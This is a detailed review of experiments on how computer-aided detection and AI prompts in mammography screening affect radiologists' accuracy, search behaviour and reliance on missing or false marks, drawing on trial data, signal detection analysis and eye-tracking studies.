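The readers' paper forms had the information needed to tell such recalls from true detections. One member of the team spent six months compiling it, according to AuntMinnieEurope's coverage of the group's presentation at a conference in June 2008. An expert radiologist first identified the cancer areas from biopsy reports. The team then traced these areas and the software's prompts onto a transparent sheet, laid it over each reader's diagram, and recorded which marks coincided.

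The team had forms for 59 of the 60 cancers. The 2008 paper gives a total of 2,889 reading sessions, and the later handbook chapter gives 5,839 reports. Fifty readers judging 59 cancers twice would produce 5,900 reports, so 2,889 is probably the number of paired reports.

The researchers excluded 14 cancers that every reader had recalled in both conditions and analysed the other 45. They counted a recall as based on the cancer if the reader had rated at least one cancer area as suspicious, or as the most suspicious area in the case.

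| Decision on the 45 less obvious cancers | Without CAD | With CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Recall resting on the cancer | 1,242 | 1,254 |
| Recall resting on another area | 196 | 196 |
| No recall | 704 | 692 |

Without CAD, readers recalled the women with cancer 67% of the time but identified the cancer only 58% of the time, so about 13.5% of the recalls rested on an area that was not the cancer. That share would fall to about 9% if the 14 obvious cancers were included and readers had always identified them. Alberdi and colleagues noted that further tests might or might not find the cancer after such a recall. They also cautioned that a different rule for what counts as identifying a cancer could raise or lower the figure.

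There were 196 misdirected recalls in each condition, but only 78 combinations of reader and cancer led to one in both. In the rest, the reader's decision in the other condition was either a recall for the right area or no recall. The researchers found no sign that CAD made misdirected recalls more or less common.

CAD did affect which cancer areas readers marked. The expert identified 82 areas in the 45 cases, and the software correctly prompted 48. For each area, the researchers compared how often readers marked it, and how often they rated it at least 3 out of 5 for suspicion, with and without CAD. A rating of 3 or more was likely to lead to recall. The table gives the changes with CAD in percentage points.

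| Cancer areas | Number | Marked at all | Rated suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly prompted | 48 | +1.6 | +2.0 |
| Unprompted or wrongly prompted | 34 | −4.7 | −3.7 |
| All | 82 | −1.0 | −0.4 |

Each figure in the bottom row is the average of the two above it, weighted by the number of areas. For suspicion, this is (48 × 2.0 − 34 × 3.7) / 82 = −0.4. Neither overall change was statistically significant, but all four changes in the upper rows were. The researchers used one-sided confidence limits, which are more lenient than the usual two-sided ones, and the increase in suspicion of prompted areas was only just significant. The falls for unprompted areas were more clearly significant. These falls are more direct evidence of harm from missing prompts than the 89 to 73 split in recall decisions, because they concern the cancer itself.

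Readers also reacted to false prompts. In a separate comparison of all prompted areas in the 45 cases, seeing a false prompt made a reader 12.3 percentage points more likely to mark the area and 4.9 points more likely to rate it suspicious. For true prompts, both increases were 2.8 points. Readers seem to have looked at many falsely prompted areas, recorded them and judged them harmless, which is strong evidence against the idea that they ignored prompts.

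False prompts made harmless areas look more suspicious, so it is puzzling that misdirected recalls did not increase. Readers may have also become less suspicious of unprompted harmless areas, as they did of unprompted cancers, and the two effects may have offset each other.

Alberdi and colleagues concluded that readers were using prompts to help them judge whether a feature was malignant, as well as to notice it. The figures support this only in part. Readers can only rate areas they notice, so if prompts help them notice more areas, they will also rate more areas as suspicious. On the correctly prompted cancers, suspicion rose slightly more than marking did, which implies that readers upgraded some areas they would have marked anyway, but the difference is less than half a percentage point. Readers may also notice an area and dismiss it without marking it, so the forms cannot fully separate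 noticing from judging.

According to AuntMinnieEurope, Eugenio Alberdi told the conference that CAD was meant to direct readers to a feature without suggesting that it might be cancer. A radiologist in the audience who regularly used CAD disagreed, saying that raising suspicion "is exactly what CAD is for".

### How opposite effects cancel out

When an aid helps with some cases and harms others, its average effect depends on the mix of cases. With CAD, the HTA readers' miss rate fell by 1.6 percentage points on cancers that the software marked correctly and rose by 2.3 points on those it got wrong. The software got about a quarter of the cancers wrong, so average sensitivity rose by about 0.6 points. If readers reacted the same way to a different set of cases, the gain would disappear when the software got 41% of the cancers wrong, and sensitivity would fall above that percentage. The estimates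 are too uncertain to make 41% a prediction, but differences in case mix could lead two trials of the same tool to opposite conclusions. The 3-point rise in Taylor's second experiment, for which the researchers had favoured cancers that the software marked, is consistent with this, though chance could also explain it.

Specificity stayed the same in the trial because only 21 of the 120 normal cases had no prompts. If a third of the normal cases had had none, and readers had reacted the same way, the false recall rate would have fallen by about 1.2 percentage points. The reduction would probably be smaller in real screening, because the HTA readers recalled 18% of healthy women, far more than readers do in ordinary practice.

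Other studies offer some support for opposite effects. Patient Care reported on an American experiment led by a researcher named Taplin, in which CAD had no overall effect on doctors' ability to detect cancer. But when the software failed to mark a visible lesion, doctors were less likely to recommend further tests than when they worked without it. In the handbook chapter, Alberdi and colleagues wrote that the experiment included 19 radiologists and 341 cases, and that sensitivity improved for visible cancers that the software prompted.

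The evidence in Health Imaging's *Evaluating CAD* is weaker. It describes a study by Cole and colleagues in which the average area under the curve was 0.71 without CAD and 0.72 with either of two products. On this measure of accuracy, guessing scores 0.5 and perfect reading scores 1. More than a quarter of the radiologists in each group improved in sensitivity, but some would probably have improved on a second reading without CAD, so this does not show that CAD helped a particular kind of reader.

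An unchanged average can also mean that readers reject most of the useful prompts. AuntMinnie's *CAD falls short of double reading for breast cancer detection* describes a later study of routine screening in which readers ignored or overruled 78% of the correct prompts on cancers they had missed. This is compatible with the HTA results, because prompts can influence many decisions and still correct few of the errors they were meant to catch.

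Povyakalo and colleagues recommended that researchers look for systematic differences between types of case and types of reader instead of relying on the average alone. But anyone who examines enough subgroups will find opposite effects in some of them by chance. The division between cancers the software got right and those it got wrong is less open to this objection because it was already an important distinction in the reliability model, whereas the division between the best six readers and the other 44 came from the results.

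Alberdi and colleagues judged that the HTA set also contained too few cancers that the software got wrong, especially cancers with no prompts at all, to give a reliable estimate of the harm from missing prompts.

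## Experiments in which the computer missed the cancer

To find out how readers respond when CAD misses a cancer, the DIRC researchers assembled a new test set in which CAD had missed two-thirds of the cancers. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) reported in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* that experienced readers using CAD recalled far fewer of these cancers than a second group did without it. The two groups consisted of different people, so the prompts may not explain all of the difference.

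### A test set on which the software did badly

The researchers wanted the results for their reliability model. R2, the maker of the ImageChecker, supplied cases from the collection it used to train its algorithm, and the researchers chose 30 normal cases and 30 cancers. The software had correctly marked 10 of the cancers, prompted only the wrong places on 11, and placed no prompts on 9.

Readers who noticed how badly the software was performing might have changed how they used it, so the researchers tried to disguise the set as a continuation of the HTA trial. The trial's three sets of 60 cases had each contained 15 to 25 cancers, of which the software correctly marked 11 to 13, so the researchers gave the new set only a few more cancers and almost as many correct prompts. The disguise seems to have worked on many readers. Only 10 of the 20 completed the questionnaire afterwards, but 8 of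 those 10 thought the set had the same proportion of cancers as before or a lower one. Five found the prompts more useful than in the trial because fewer were distracting.

These 20 readers had all taken part in the HTA trial. They judged each case once, with prompts, and recalled 52% of the cancers, compared with the 76% that all the trial's readers had recalled using CAD. Either the software's failures had misled them or the cancers were unusually hard to see. To find out which, the researchers asked 19 other readers to judge the same cases without CAD, and they recalled 68% of the cancers.

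The cancers were hard to detect. Six senior readers from the unaided group reviewed them again, knowing where each one was. For five cancers, at least two of these readers commented that they could see nothing even with a magnifying glass. The researchers classed six cancers as probably undetectable, four that the computer had left unmarked and two that it had marked incorrectly, and recalculated the results for the other 24. The table gives the share of correct decisions.

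| Type of case | Number | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, incorrectly marked | 9 | 55% | 67% |
| Cancer, unmarked | 5 | 33% | 54% |
| All cancers | 24 | 61% | 73% |
| Normal, one or more prompts | 12 | 92% | 87% |
| Normal, no prompts | 18 | 94% | 88% |

The differences were statistically significant for unmarked cancers, incorrectly marked cancers and all cancers together, but not for correctly marked cancers. Average specificity was 90% with CAD and 86% without. That difference could be due to chance, although the improvement on normal cases without prompts was significant by itself.

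The six excluded cancers may not have been "undetectable". The published averages imply that readers without CAD recalled them nearly half the time, far more often than they recalled normal cases, while readers with CAD recalled them less than a fifth of the time. But the judges rated most of these films as dense and of poor technical quality, so some readers may have recalled the women without seeing a cancer. Leaving the six out is the more cautious choice and narrows the gap in sensitivity from 16 percentage points to 12.

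It also leaves only five unmarked cancers, so the 21-point gap on these amounts to about one cancer per reader. Alberdi and colleagues reported a p-value below 0.001 for this gap, but a large number of readers cannot make up for so few cancers, and another five might have given a quite different result.

### How comparable the two groups were

The researchers could not assign readers to the groups at random, because they planned the unaided group only after seeing the first results. Twelve of the 20 readers with CAD were radiologists, compared with 6 of the 19 without. Only 11 of the unaided readers had taken part in the HTA trial. Both groups read the original films. The readers with CAD also had a printout of the digitised mammograms, while the unaided readers had an abstract diagram of the breasts on which to mark what they found.

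The correctly marked cancers offer a rough check on whether the two groups of readers were otherwise alike. If the prompts were the only difference and worked as intended, readers with CAD should have done at least as well on these cancers as readers without it, but they scored 9 points lower. This may be chance, or the readers with CAD may have been less willing to recall anyone. If such reluctance lowered their scores by 9 points on every type of cancer, the software's errors would account for only 3 points of the 12-point gap on incorrectly marked cancers and 12 points of the 21-point gap on unmarked ones.

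That adjustment is crude, partly because CAD may have harmed readers' decisions on cancers it marked correctly. In their handbook chapter, Alberdi and colleagues suggested that a reader may take a correct prompt less seriously when obviously false ones surround it. Still, the result for unmarked cancers holds up better after the adjustment than the result for incorrectly marked ones.

The readers had also learned from the HTA trial to expect better software. In that trial it had missed about a quarter of the cancers, and each set of 60 cases had contained only one or two cancers without prompts. Nobody told the readers that this had changed. Alberdi and colleagues accepted that these expectations could have influenced how readers approached the cancers the software missed. They also cited evidence that radiologists judge images differently when disease is common, but both of their groups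 saw the same cases, so the high proportion of cancers is unlikely to explain the gap between the groups.

### Seeing less or recalling less readily

Readers may miss more cancers because they have become worse at telling cancers from normal cases, or because they want stronger evidence before they recall anyone. Signal detection theory is a way to separate the two. It assumes that every case arouses some degree of suspicion in the reader. The degree of suspicion follows one bell curve for normal cases and another, with the same width but a higher average, for cancers. The reader recalls a woman if suspicion exceeds a threshold.

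The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is called d-prime (d′), and it measures how well the reader distinguishes cancers from normal cases. The position of the threshold is called the criterion (c). It is zero halfway between the two averages, and a higher value means that the reader is less willing to recall. If H is the share of cancers recalled and F the share of normal cases recalled, then:

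d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1.

The values below are calculated from the averages that Alberdi and colleagues published for the 24 cancers and 30 normal cases. Their paper does not include this analysis. For readers with CAD, H is 0.61 and F is 0.10, which gives z-values of 0.28 and −1.28. For readers without CAD, H is 0.73 and F is 0.14, which gives z-values of 0.61 and −1.08.

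| Cases | d′ with CAD | d′ without CAD | c with CAD | c without CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.56 | 1.69 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| No prompts | 1.11 | 1.28 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| Prompts only in the wrong places | 1.53 | 1.57 | 0.64 | 0.34 |

The largest differences are in the criterion. If readers had kept a d′ of 1.69 and only raised their criterion until they wrongly recalled 10% of normal cases, their sensitivity would have fallen from 73% to about 66%. The higher criterion accounts for 7 of the 12 percentage points lost, and the other 5 would reflect poorer discrimination.

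Even those 5 points are doubtful. The paper gives overall specificity as 90% with CAD and 86% without, but its separate figures for normal cases with prompts and normal cases without them average 93% with CAD and 88% without. With the higher figures, d′ is 1.77 for both groups, and a difference in willingness to recall would explain the whole gap in sensitivity. These values of d′ are also only approximate, because they come from averages pooled over many readers and cases, and nobody can calculate a confidence interval for them without the individual decisions.

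A higher criterion may mean that readers searched less, rather than that they saw the cancers and decided against recall. Someone who stops searching early will find fewer cancers and fewer harmless features that look suspicious, so both kinds of recall will fall. Suppose that readers with CAD treated 61% of the cases without prompts as the unaided readers did, and barely looked at the other 39% and recalled none of them. They would recall 33% of the unmarked cancers and 7% of the unmarked normal cases, close to the actual figures of 33% and 6%.

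The calculation counts against the idea that CAD simply confused readers. Confusion alone would have made them recall fewer cancers and more normal cases, but they recalled fewer of both.

CAD can also make readers more willing to recall. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* describes 19 radiologists who read 120 cases, including 31 interval cancers, with and without the software. With CAD, they identified 42.1% of the cancers instead of 32.2%, but they also recalled 23.9% of the women without cancer instead of 16.9%. By the same calculation, d′ was 0.49 without CAD and 0.51 with it, while the criterion fell from 0.71 to 0.45. The software marked 82% of the normal cases in this experiment, compared with 40% in Alberdi and colleagues' set. The readers therefore saw many more prompts that might worry them and far fewer unmarked cases that might reassure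 them, which could explain why the threshold moved the other way.

### How a missing prompt could do harm

Alberdi and colleagues considered three explanations for the harm in their two publications.

Readers who have learned that cases without prompts are nearly always normal may search those cases less carefully and never notice the cancer. Linda Skitka's group had explained omission errors in their flight simulator this way, as a loss of vigilance. A wrong prompt might have a similar effect if a reader checks the marked area, finds nothing and moves on. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* discusses this early quitting as a possible reason false marks do harm. Psychologists often call the loss of vigilance complacency, but in the handbook chapter Alberdi and colleagues objected to the word because it implies the user is at fault, when the problem may be the tool's design.

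**Reassurance.** A reader may notice an ambiguous feature, see that the software has not marked it, and conclude that it is harmless.

Some evidence for this comes from the HTA trial, in which readers chose between "recall", "discuss but probably recall", "discuss but probably no recall" and "no recall". Alberdi and colleagues looked at cases where a reader had chosen one of the two middle options without CAD. With CAD, readers' decisions on the normal cases in this group tended to move towards "no recall", while their decisions on the cancers showed no such pattern. Some of the movement would have happened even without CAD, because a reader who is unsure about a normal case one day will often be surer on another. But for the same reason, uncertain decisions on cancers should have moved towards "recall". Perhaps missing prompts cancelled out that improvement.

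Readers who expect prompts may raise their threshold for recall in advance, holding back a recall until they see what the software marks. If it leaves a cancer unmarked, they may then not recall the woman, and this would not break the manufacturers' rule. In the handbook chapter, Alberdi and colleagues doubted that rules could prevent this.

Other researchers have described the same worry as a "safety net" that makes the first search careless. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports experiments that count against this idea. Participants who searched a mammogram before seeing the prompts missed fewer cancers than those who saw the prompts from the start. However, both groups used CAD, so the comparison does not show whether either searched less carefully than people who expect no help.

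More than one of these processes may have been at work, but the published comparison covers only final decisions, so it does not show which. If researchers recorded each reader's decisions both before and after the prompts appeared, reassurance would show up as a recall that the reader cancelled. A threshold that shifted in advance would affect the first decision, which researchers could compare with the decisions of readers who expected no prompts. To detect a weaker search, they would need eye tracking to record where readers looked.

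### Was it wrong to rely on a blank case?

If readers used missing prompts as evidence against cancer, they may have been reasoning sensibly from what they knew. In the new test set, 9 of the 30 cancers and 18 of the 30 normal cases had no prompts. The chance of cancer was 1 in 2 across the whole set, but 1 in 3 (9 of 27) among cases without prompts. A missing prompt therefore made cancer less likely, but a 1 in 3 chance is still too high to be reassuring.

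The paper gives inconsistent figures for the number of normal cases without prompts. Its breakdown of the set lists 18, but its text gives the software's specificity as 27%, which would mean only 8. With the lower figure, cancers would have made up 9 of the 17 cases without prompts, and readers could have learned almost nothing from a lack of prompts. The breakdown is probably right, since its entries add up to the correct totals.

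Readers did not know any of this. In the HTA trial, each set had contained one or two blank cancers and 6 to 11 blank normal cases, so the chance of cancer in a blank case was between 1 in 12 and 1 in 4, compared with 1 in 3 overall. A prompt was much less informative, because the software had also marked most of the normal cases. Alberdi and colleagues noted more generally that when a tool marks nearly everything, the absence of a mark is more informative than its presence. They also cited J. Meyer's work on warning systems, which suggests that people are not necessarily wrong to take no action when a system gives no warning, since responding to every possible hazard has drawbacks.

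A conference abstract on the same experiment, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005), *Automation Bias in Medical Decision Making*, describes reliance on missing prompts as arguably rational for normal cases, though harmful for cancers that are hard to detect. This cannot settle the matter, because a reader does not know which cases are normal. (The abstract's figures for unmarked cancers, 46% with CAD and 88% without, also look like a slip. In the full paper, they are the unaided readers' scores on unmarked cancers and unmarked normal cases.)

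A better test considers only the unmarked cases that a reader would have recalled unaided, since these are the recalls that reassurance can cancel. Without CAD, readers recalled 46% of the 9 unmarked cancers (about 4) and 12% of the 18 unmarked normal cases (about 2). Cancelling these recalls would have spared about one false recall for every two cancers missed, which is clearly a bad exchange.

The calculation could differ in ordinary screening. In the earlier illustration of 1,000 women, about 330 normal cases and 0.8 cancers had no prompts. A reader who recalls 5% of these normal cases and half of these cancers will recall about 17 women, of whom roughly 1 in 40 will have cancer. If a programme normally recalls nine women for each cancer it finds, deciding not to recall most of these 17 might be defensible. These rates are assumptions for illustration, but they suggest that a habit of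 dismissing unprompted cases, which made sense in the clinic, could have done serious harm in the experiment.

Even in the clinic, this reasoning would not justify ignoring a feature that looks strongly suspicious. The 1 in 40 figure is an average over doubtful and convincing findings, and a reader should give a missing prompt more weight when the image gives only slight cause for concern. The right weight is also harder to judge when the software rarely fails.

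In the handbook chapter, Alberdi and colleagues questioned the common assumption that these errors disappear as users learn a tool's weaknesses. Readers learn from experience that the software can fail, but also that when it marks nothing, there is usually no cancer. They are most likely to notice its failures on cancers they can find without help, because when they and the software miss the same cancer, nothing in the reading room shows that either was wrong.

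### Experiments that varied the prompts or retested the same readers

Other experiments avoided the main weakness of the 2004 comparison by having each reader work both with and without CAD. In *Soft-copy mammographic readings with different computer-assisted detection cuing environments*, Zheng and colleagues (2001) also controlled how accurate the prompts were. Seven radiologists read 120 cases on a computer screen. Of these, 85 had at least one abnormality, with 57 masses and 38 clusters of microcalcifications in total. Each radiologist read under five conditions, one of which had no prompts. The other four combined two levels of sensitivity (prompts on 90% or 50% of the abnormalities) with two rates of false prompts (an average of 0.5 or 2 per image).

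The radiologists performed significantly better with the most accurate prompts than they did alone, but their performance declined as the prompts became less accurate. When the researchers lowered the prompts' sensitivity and added false prompts, the radiologists missed significantly more abnormalities in the areas without prompts. The trends were the same for all seven radiologists. Because the same people read the same images under every condition, a difference in skill or caution between groups cannot explain the result. However, the highest rate of false prompts was two per image, or about eight in a standard case of four images, compared with the average of about two per case reported for the ImageChecker.

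A companion experiment may help explain how false prompts do harm. In *Detecting abnormalities in noncued areas of digitized mammograms*, Poller, Zheng and colleagues (2002) had a single reader report only abnormalities outside the prompted areas, on a set with the same numbers of masses and clusters. The reader found 43% to 60% of the unprompted abnormalities, compared with 76% when the images had no prompts. That comparison may exaggerate the harm, because the abnormalities that software leaves unprompted are often harder to find.

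The reader found fewer unprompted abnormalities when false prompts increased from 0.5 to 2 per image. The reader's task was to search the unmarked areas, so the absence of a prompt should not have reassured them. More likely, the extra marks distracted them or made them stop searching too soon. The evidence is suggestive at best because it comes from only one reader.

The same group published another experiment, *Detection and classification performance levels of mammographic masses* (Zheng, Swensson and colleagues, 2004). Alberdi and colleagues cited it in the handbook chapter as further evidence that poor prompting makes readers worse at detecting cancers the software has not marked.

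An American experiment by Stephen Taplin and colleagues (2006) also found harm from missing prompts. They selected 341 mammograms from more than 56,000 taken at screening between 1996 and 1998. According to Patient Care's *For Mammogram's Meaning, Radiologists Reign Over Computer*, 114 of the women stayed free of cancer for two years, 114 developed it within a year, and 113 developed it the following year. Each of the 19 radiologists read the set with and without CAD in sessions six months apart, which made individual cases harder to remember.

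For cancers that appeared within a year, sensitivity was 63.2% without CAD and 62% with it. The average concealed a difference between marked and unmarked cancers:

| Cancers appearing within a year | Without CAD | With CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Marked by the software | 82.7% | 83.1% |
| Unmarked | 37.4% | 30.1% |

With CAD, the radiologists missed about a fifth of the unmarked cancers they would otherwise have identified, and they identified almost no additional marked ones. The effect of CAD differed significantly between marked and unmarked cancers, and Patient Care reported a similar pattern for the cancers that appeared later. CAD also made the radiologists slightly better at recognising women without cancer, so, as in the 2004 experiment, they recalled fewer healthy women as well as fewer women with unmarked cancers. Taplin thought the radiologists may have deferred to the software over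 their own judgment, and remarked that "it is hard to ignore the technology".

Zheng's group, Taplin's group and Alberdi and colleagues all found that readers missed more of the cancers the software hadn't marked when they used CAD than when they didn't. Because the studies used different readers, images and designs, the unequal groups in the 2004 experiment are unlikely to explain the whole effect, although they may well have exaggerated it. With CAD, detection of unmarked cancers fell by 21 percentage points in the British experiment and 7 in the American one. The American figure is the better guide because the same radiologists read with and without CAD.

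The three groups' results agree less well on correct prompts. Zheng's radiologists clearly benefited from the most accurate prompts, Taplin's hardly benefited, and Alberdi and colleagues' readers did slightly worse on correctly marked cancers than the group without CAD. How much the harm matters in practice therefore depends on how often the software misses a cancer and how much its correct prompts help. If software fails to mark 10% to 25% of cancers, a loss of 7 percentage points in sensitivity on those cancers would lower overall sensitivity by 0.7 to 1.8 points. To offset this, correct prompts would have to raise sensitivity on the other cancers by 0.8 to 2.4 points, more than the 0.4 points that Taplin's radiologists gained.

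## Eye tracking and visual search experiments

Eye trackers record where on the image a reader's eyes stop and for how long. They can help to show whether the reader looked at a missed cancer, which the final decision does not reveal, and so help to distinguish two ways in which CAD might do harm. Readers might search less when the software has marked nothing, in which case their eyes should never reach some of the cancers, or they might look at a cancer and dismiss it because the missing prompt reassures them.

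### What a gaze recording can separate

The eyes cross an image in jumps and take in detail during the pauses, called fixations. In 1978 Kundel and colleagues used fixations to sort missed nodules on chest X-rays into three kinds of error. In a search error, the eyes never land on the nodule. In a recognition error, they land on it but stay for less than about half a second in total. In a decision error, they stay longer, but the reader still does not report the nodule.

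Wolfe, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *What do experts look at and what do experts find*, applied the same scheme to 17 readers, most of them radiologists or radiologists in training. Each looked for masses in 80 mammograms, 60 of which contained one. The researchers counted a reader's gaze as reaching a mass if it landed inside a box around the mass or within 1.5 degrees of its centre, about 1.3 centimetres on the screen. The table compares their results with those of earlier mammogram studies by Kundel's group and Krupinski.

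| Missed lesions | Search errors | Recognition errors | Decision errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kundel, chest X-rays | 30% | 25% | 45% |
| Krupinski, experts | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Krupinski, novices | 29% | 42% | 29% |
| Wolfe, all misses | 34% | 27% | 39% |
| Wolfe, misses with no false alarm | 25% | 25% | 50% |

The last row leaves out cases where the reader clicked on the wrong place. A click ended the trial, so those readers had less chance to reach the real mass. The close match with Krupinski's experts is limited evidence, because her three experts missed only eight cancers between them.

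Still, readers looked at about two-thirds or more of the missed lesions in every row. If search and recognition errors both count as oversights, then oversights make up half of the experts' misses, the same share that Hologic gave in its manual. The experts looked at the other missed cancers for some time but did not report them.

These categories describe eye movements, which are an imperfect guide to what the reader noticed. Wolfe and colleagues found that when a reader's eyes were within 2 degrees of a mass, one of the next three eye movements landed on it only about a third of the time. They also described an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched a lung scan for nodules. The scan included a picture of a gorilla about 48 times the size of an average nodule, and 83% of the radiologists failed to report it, although most of those had looked at or near it. A long fixation on a cancer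 therefore does not prove that the reader considered it and judged it harmless.

### Why people miss what seldom appears

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Melina Kunar, a psychologist at the University of Warwick, reviewed the evidence in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe's group, volunteers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

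Two changes in behaviour seem to explain why people miss more targets when targets are rare. Searchers give up sooner when they expect to find nothing, and Rich and colleagues (2008) found that they made fewer eye movements and more often failed to look at the target. They also want stronger evidence before they report a target, which in signal detection terms is a higher criterion. The habit of pressing the "absent" key, which some researchers had suggested as the explanation, accounts for only part of the effect, since people still missed more of the rare targets after experimenters had removed such slips.

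*Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation*, a doctoral thesis by Gommers (2026), quotes Wolfe and Evans's summary of the effect: "If you don't find it often, you often don't find it". Doctors show the effect as well as volunteers. Kunar cited clinical studies in which doctors were less likely to detect blood clots in the lung and wrist fractures when these were less common. When Evans and colleagues (2013) inserted known cancers into ordinary clinical reading, trained readers missed 30% of them.

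The prevalence effect gives a reason to expect harm from missing prompts. In the earlier illustration of 1,000 women, the chance of cancer was 1 in 125 overall but about 1 in 400 in cases without prompts. Readers who have learned this from experience are, in effect, searching for a rarer target when no prompts appear. If they respond as Wolfe's volunteers did, they will stop searching sooner and also demand more evidence, so the two explanations of harm could both be true.

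Nearly all the experiments use test sets enriched with cancers, and readers probably search these sets more thoroughly than ordinary cases. This makes the results harder to apply to routine screening. An experiment by Drew and colleagues (2020) suggests that bad prompts could also do more harm in practice. People looked for a letter T among Ls, and incorrect marks did more damage when only 10% of the displays contained a T than when the letter was common.

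### Untrained searchers with prompts

A radiologist would have to read thousands of cases to see enough cancers at realistic prevalence, so Kunar's group recruits people with no medical background, mostly students. This approach assumes that experts and novices search in basically the same way. In a 2017 experiment, her group trained volunteers to find cancers in mammograms and showed the CAD prompts together with the image. The volunteers missed few cancers that had a correct prompt. When the prompt was in the wrong place or absent, they missed more cancers than volunteers who never had CAD. Kunar called this over-reliance and cited Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012) as further evidence that people come to depend on marks shown with the image.

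Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, again found over-reliance on CAD in three experiments, one of which had targets in only 10% of the images. The over-reliance persisted even after strong warnings that CAD could be wrong.

Eye movements suggest that reduced search is one cause. Kunar reported that Drew's group and her own had both found evidence of over-reliance in gaze recordings. She also described an experiment by Du-Crow and colleagues (2019) on the concern that CAD acts as a safety net. Volunteers searched each image before any prompts appeared, and they covered less of it when they expected prompts than when they did not. Neither the presence nor the absence of a prompt could have influenced this first search, so the expectation of help must have been enough to reduce it.

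### From students to expert readers

Some evidence supports the assumption that experts and novices search alike. Wolfe and colleagues found no significant differences in accuracy or speed between six mammography specialists and seven residents (doctors training in radiology). Performance depended much more on the image than on the person. But the groups were small, and residents already know what a mammogram looks like. The researchers also used single images at reduced resolution, which may have hidden the specialists' advantage.

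The laboratory tasks required less judgement than screening does. Kunar and Watson took four cancers and four benign masses from a database and pasted them into normal mammograms, in positions where each was "clearly distinguishable once fixated". Participants practised on the same eight masses until they could recognise them. Anyone who looked at a cancer was therefore likely to identify it, so most misses had to come from inadequate search. When experts read real mammograms, half of the cancers they miss may be ones they looked at for some time. Because the task removed most of the difficulty of judging a mass, it cannot show how much prompts alter that judgement.

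The prompts were also correct far more often than those of the old CAD products. In the first of these experiments, half of the 400 images contained a mass. The software marked the mass in 60% of those images, marked somewhere else in 20% and marked nothing in 20%. It also marked a quarter of the normal images, so 57% of all prompts lay on a mass. At the same marking rates, the figure would be about 20% if only a tenth of the images contained a mass. In the screening illustration, fewer than 1 prompt in 100 pointed to a cancer, so a student had much more reason to rely on the prompts than a radiologist using the ImageChecker.

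The direction of the effect seems most likely to transfer. People who expect help search less and miss more of what the software leaves unmarked. The size of the effect probably does not transfer, since it depends on how hard the cancers are to judge and how much reason the searcher has to trust the prompts.

### Radiologists reading with AI

Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), tracked the eyes of 12 Dutch screening radiologists with 4 to 32 years of experience. Each read 150 cases, half of them cancers, with and without the AI tool Transpara. The tool assigned each case to a risk category, and the radiologist could click a button to see marked regions scored from 1 to 100.

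| Average | Without AI | With AI | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.93 | 0.97 | < 0.001 |
| Sensitivity | 81.7% | 87.2% | 0.06 |
| Specificity | 89.0% | 91.1% | 0.46 |
| Reading time | 29.4 s | 30.8 s | 0.33 |
| Breast area covered by fixations | 11.1% | 9.5% | 0.004 |
| Time spent looking at the lesion | 4.4 s | 5.4 s | 0.006 |
| Time before first looking at the lesion | 3.4 s | 3.8 s | 0.13 |

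The radiologists looked at about a seventh less of the breast with AI, yet their accuracy improved. The signal detection calculation used for the 2004 experiment gives a d-prime of 2.13 without AI and 2.48 with it, while the criterion changes little, from 0.16 to 0.11. On these averages, the radiologists became better at telling cancers from normal cases and no more reluctant to recall women.

Lower coverage can have a harmless cause. Wolfe's group found that readers cover less of an image when they find the target than when there is none, so an AI mark that leads them to a cancer may end the search early. The group also found no evidence that readers had covered too little of the image when they missed a mass. But finding cancers sooner cannot fully explain the lower coverage. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* gives an example in which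 one radiologist's coverage of a cancer-free woman's mammogram fell from 12.3% to 9.2% with AI, which had rated her case low risk.

The risk category seems to have influenced how long radiologists looked. With AI, they spent less time on low-risk cases and more on medium-high-risk ones, according to *Sharper screening AI boosts radiologist accuracy and focus*, a summary of the study. In RSNA's press release *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), Gommers suggested that low scores had probably reassured them. Radiologists also covered more of the breast before they displayed the marks than afterwards, according to the summary. The marks may have narrowed their search, or they may simply have finished looking at the rest by then.

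AI did not significantly change the rates of search, recognition or decision errors. But the radiologists missed only about 14 cancers each without AI and 10 with it, too few to detect anything but a large shift between the three kinds of error. The AI was also very accurate. Wolfe pointed out in an editorial that it outperformed the radiologists even when they had its help. It probably missed few cancers, and those are the ones on which a shorter search would do harm.

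Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, chose cases on which AI did badly. Ten readers from the NHS screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with an AI tool from Lunit. The AI had missed 14 of the 40 cancers and wrongly marked 14 of the 20 normal cases. On the 14 cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% (10 cancers recalled) without AI to 39% (5 or 6 recalled) with it.

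The readers' gaze changed much less. On the cancers that the AI missed, they made 0.44 fixations a second instead of 0.47, a drop of about 6%. On wrongly marked normal cases, the average fixation shortened from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) attributed the undetected cancers to "reduced search effort and fewer pauses" and added that correct AI output had not altered fixations.

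Such a small change in gaze seems unlikely to explain the loss of almost half the detections. The measure is also hard to interpret. People normally move their eyes three or four times a second, so a rate below one fixation every two seconds must leave out most fixations, perhaps because the researchers counted only certain kinds. A fixation rate also does not show how much of the breast the readers examined or whether they looked at the cancer.

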